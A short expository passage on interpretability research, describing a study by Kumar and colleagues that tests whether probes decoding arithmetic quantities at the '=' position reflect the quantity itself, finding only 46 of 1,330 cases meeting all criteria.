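Few probing results may pass a full set of tests. Kumar and colleagues studied the final "=" in two-digit sums and products, and could decode a quantity in 89% of the cases they tested. However, a probe could often succeed by detecting a related quantity. In 23 × 17, for example, the last digit of the answer follows from 3 × 7. The researchers then tested whether the states formed a specific shape, whether that shape belonged to the quantity itself, and whether the output depended on it. Of the 1,330 cases with a verdict on the second question, only 46 met all the criteria. The researchers consider this count conservative because each test had its own threshold.
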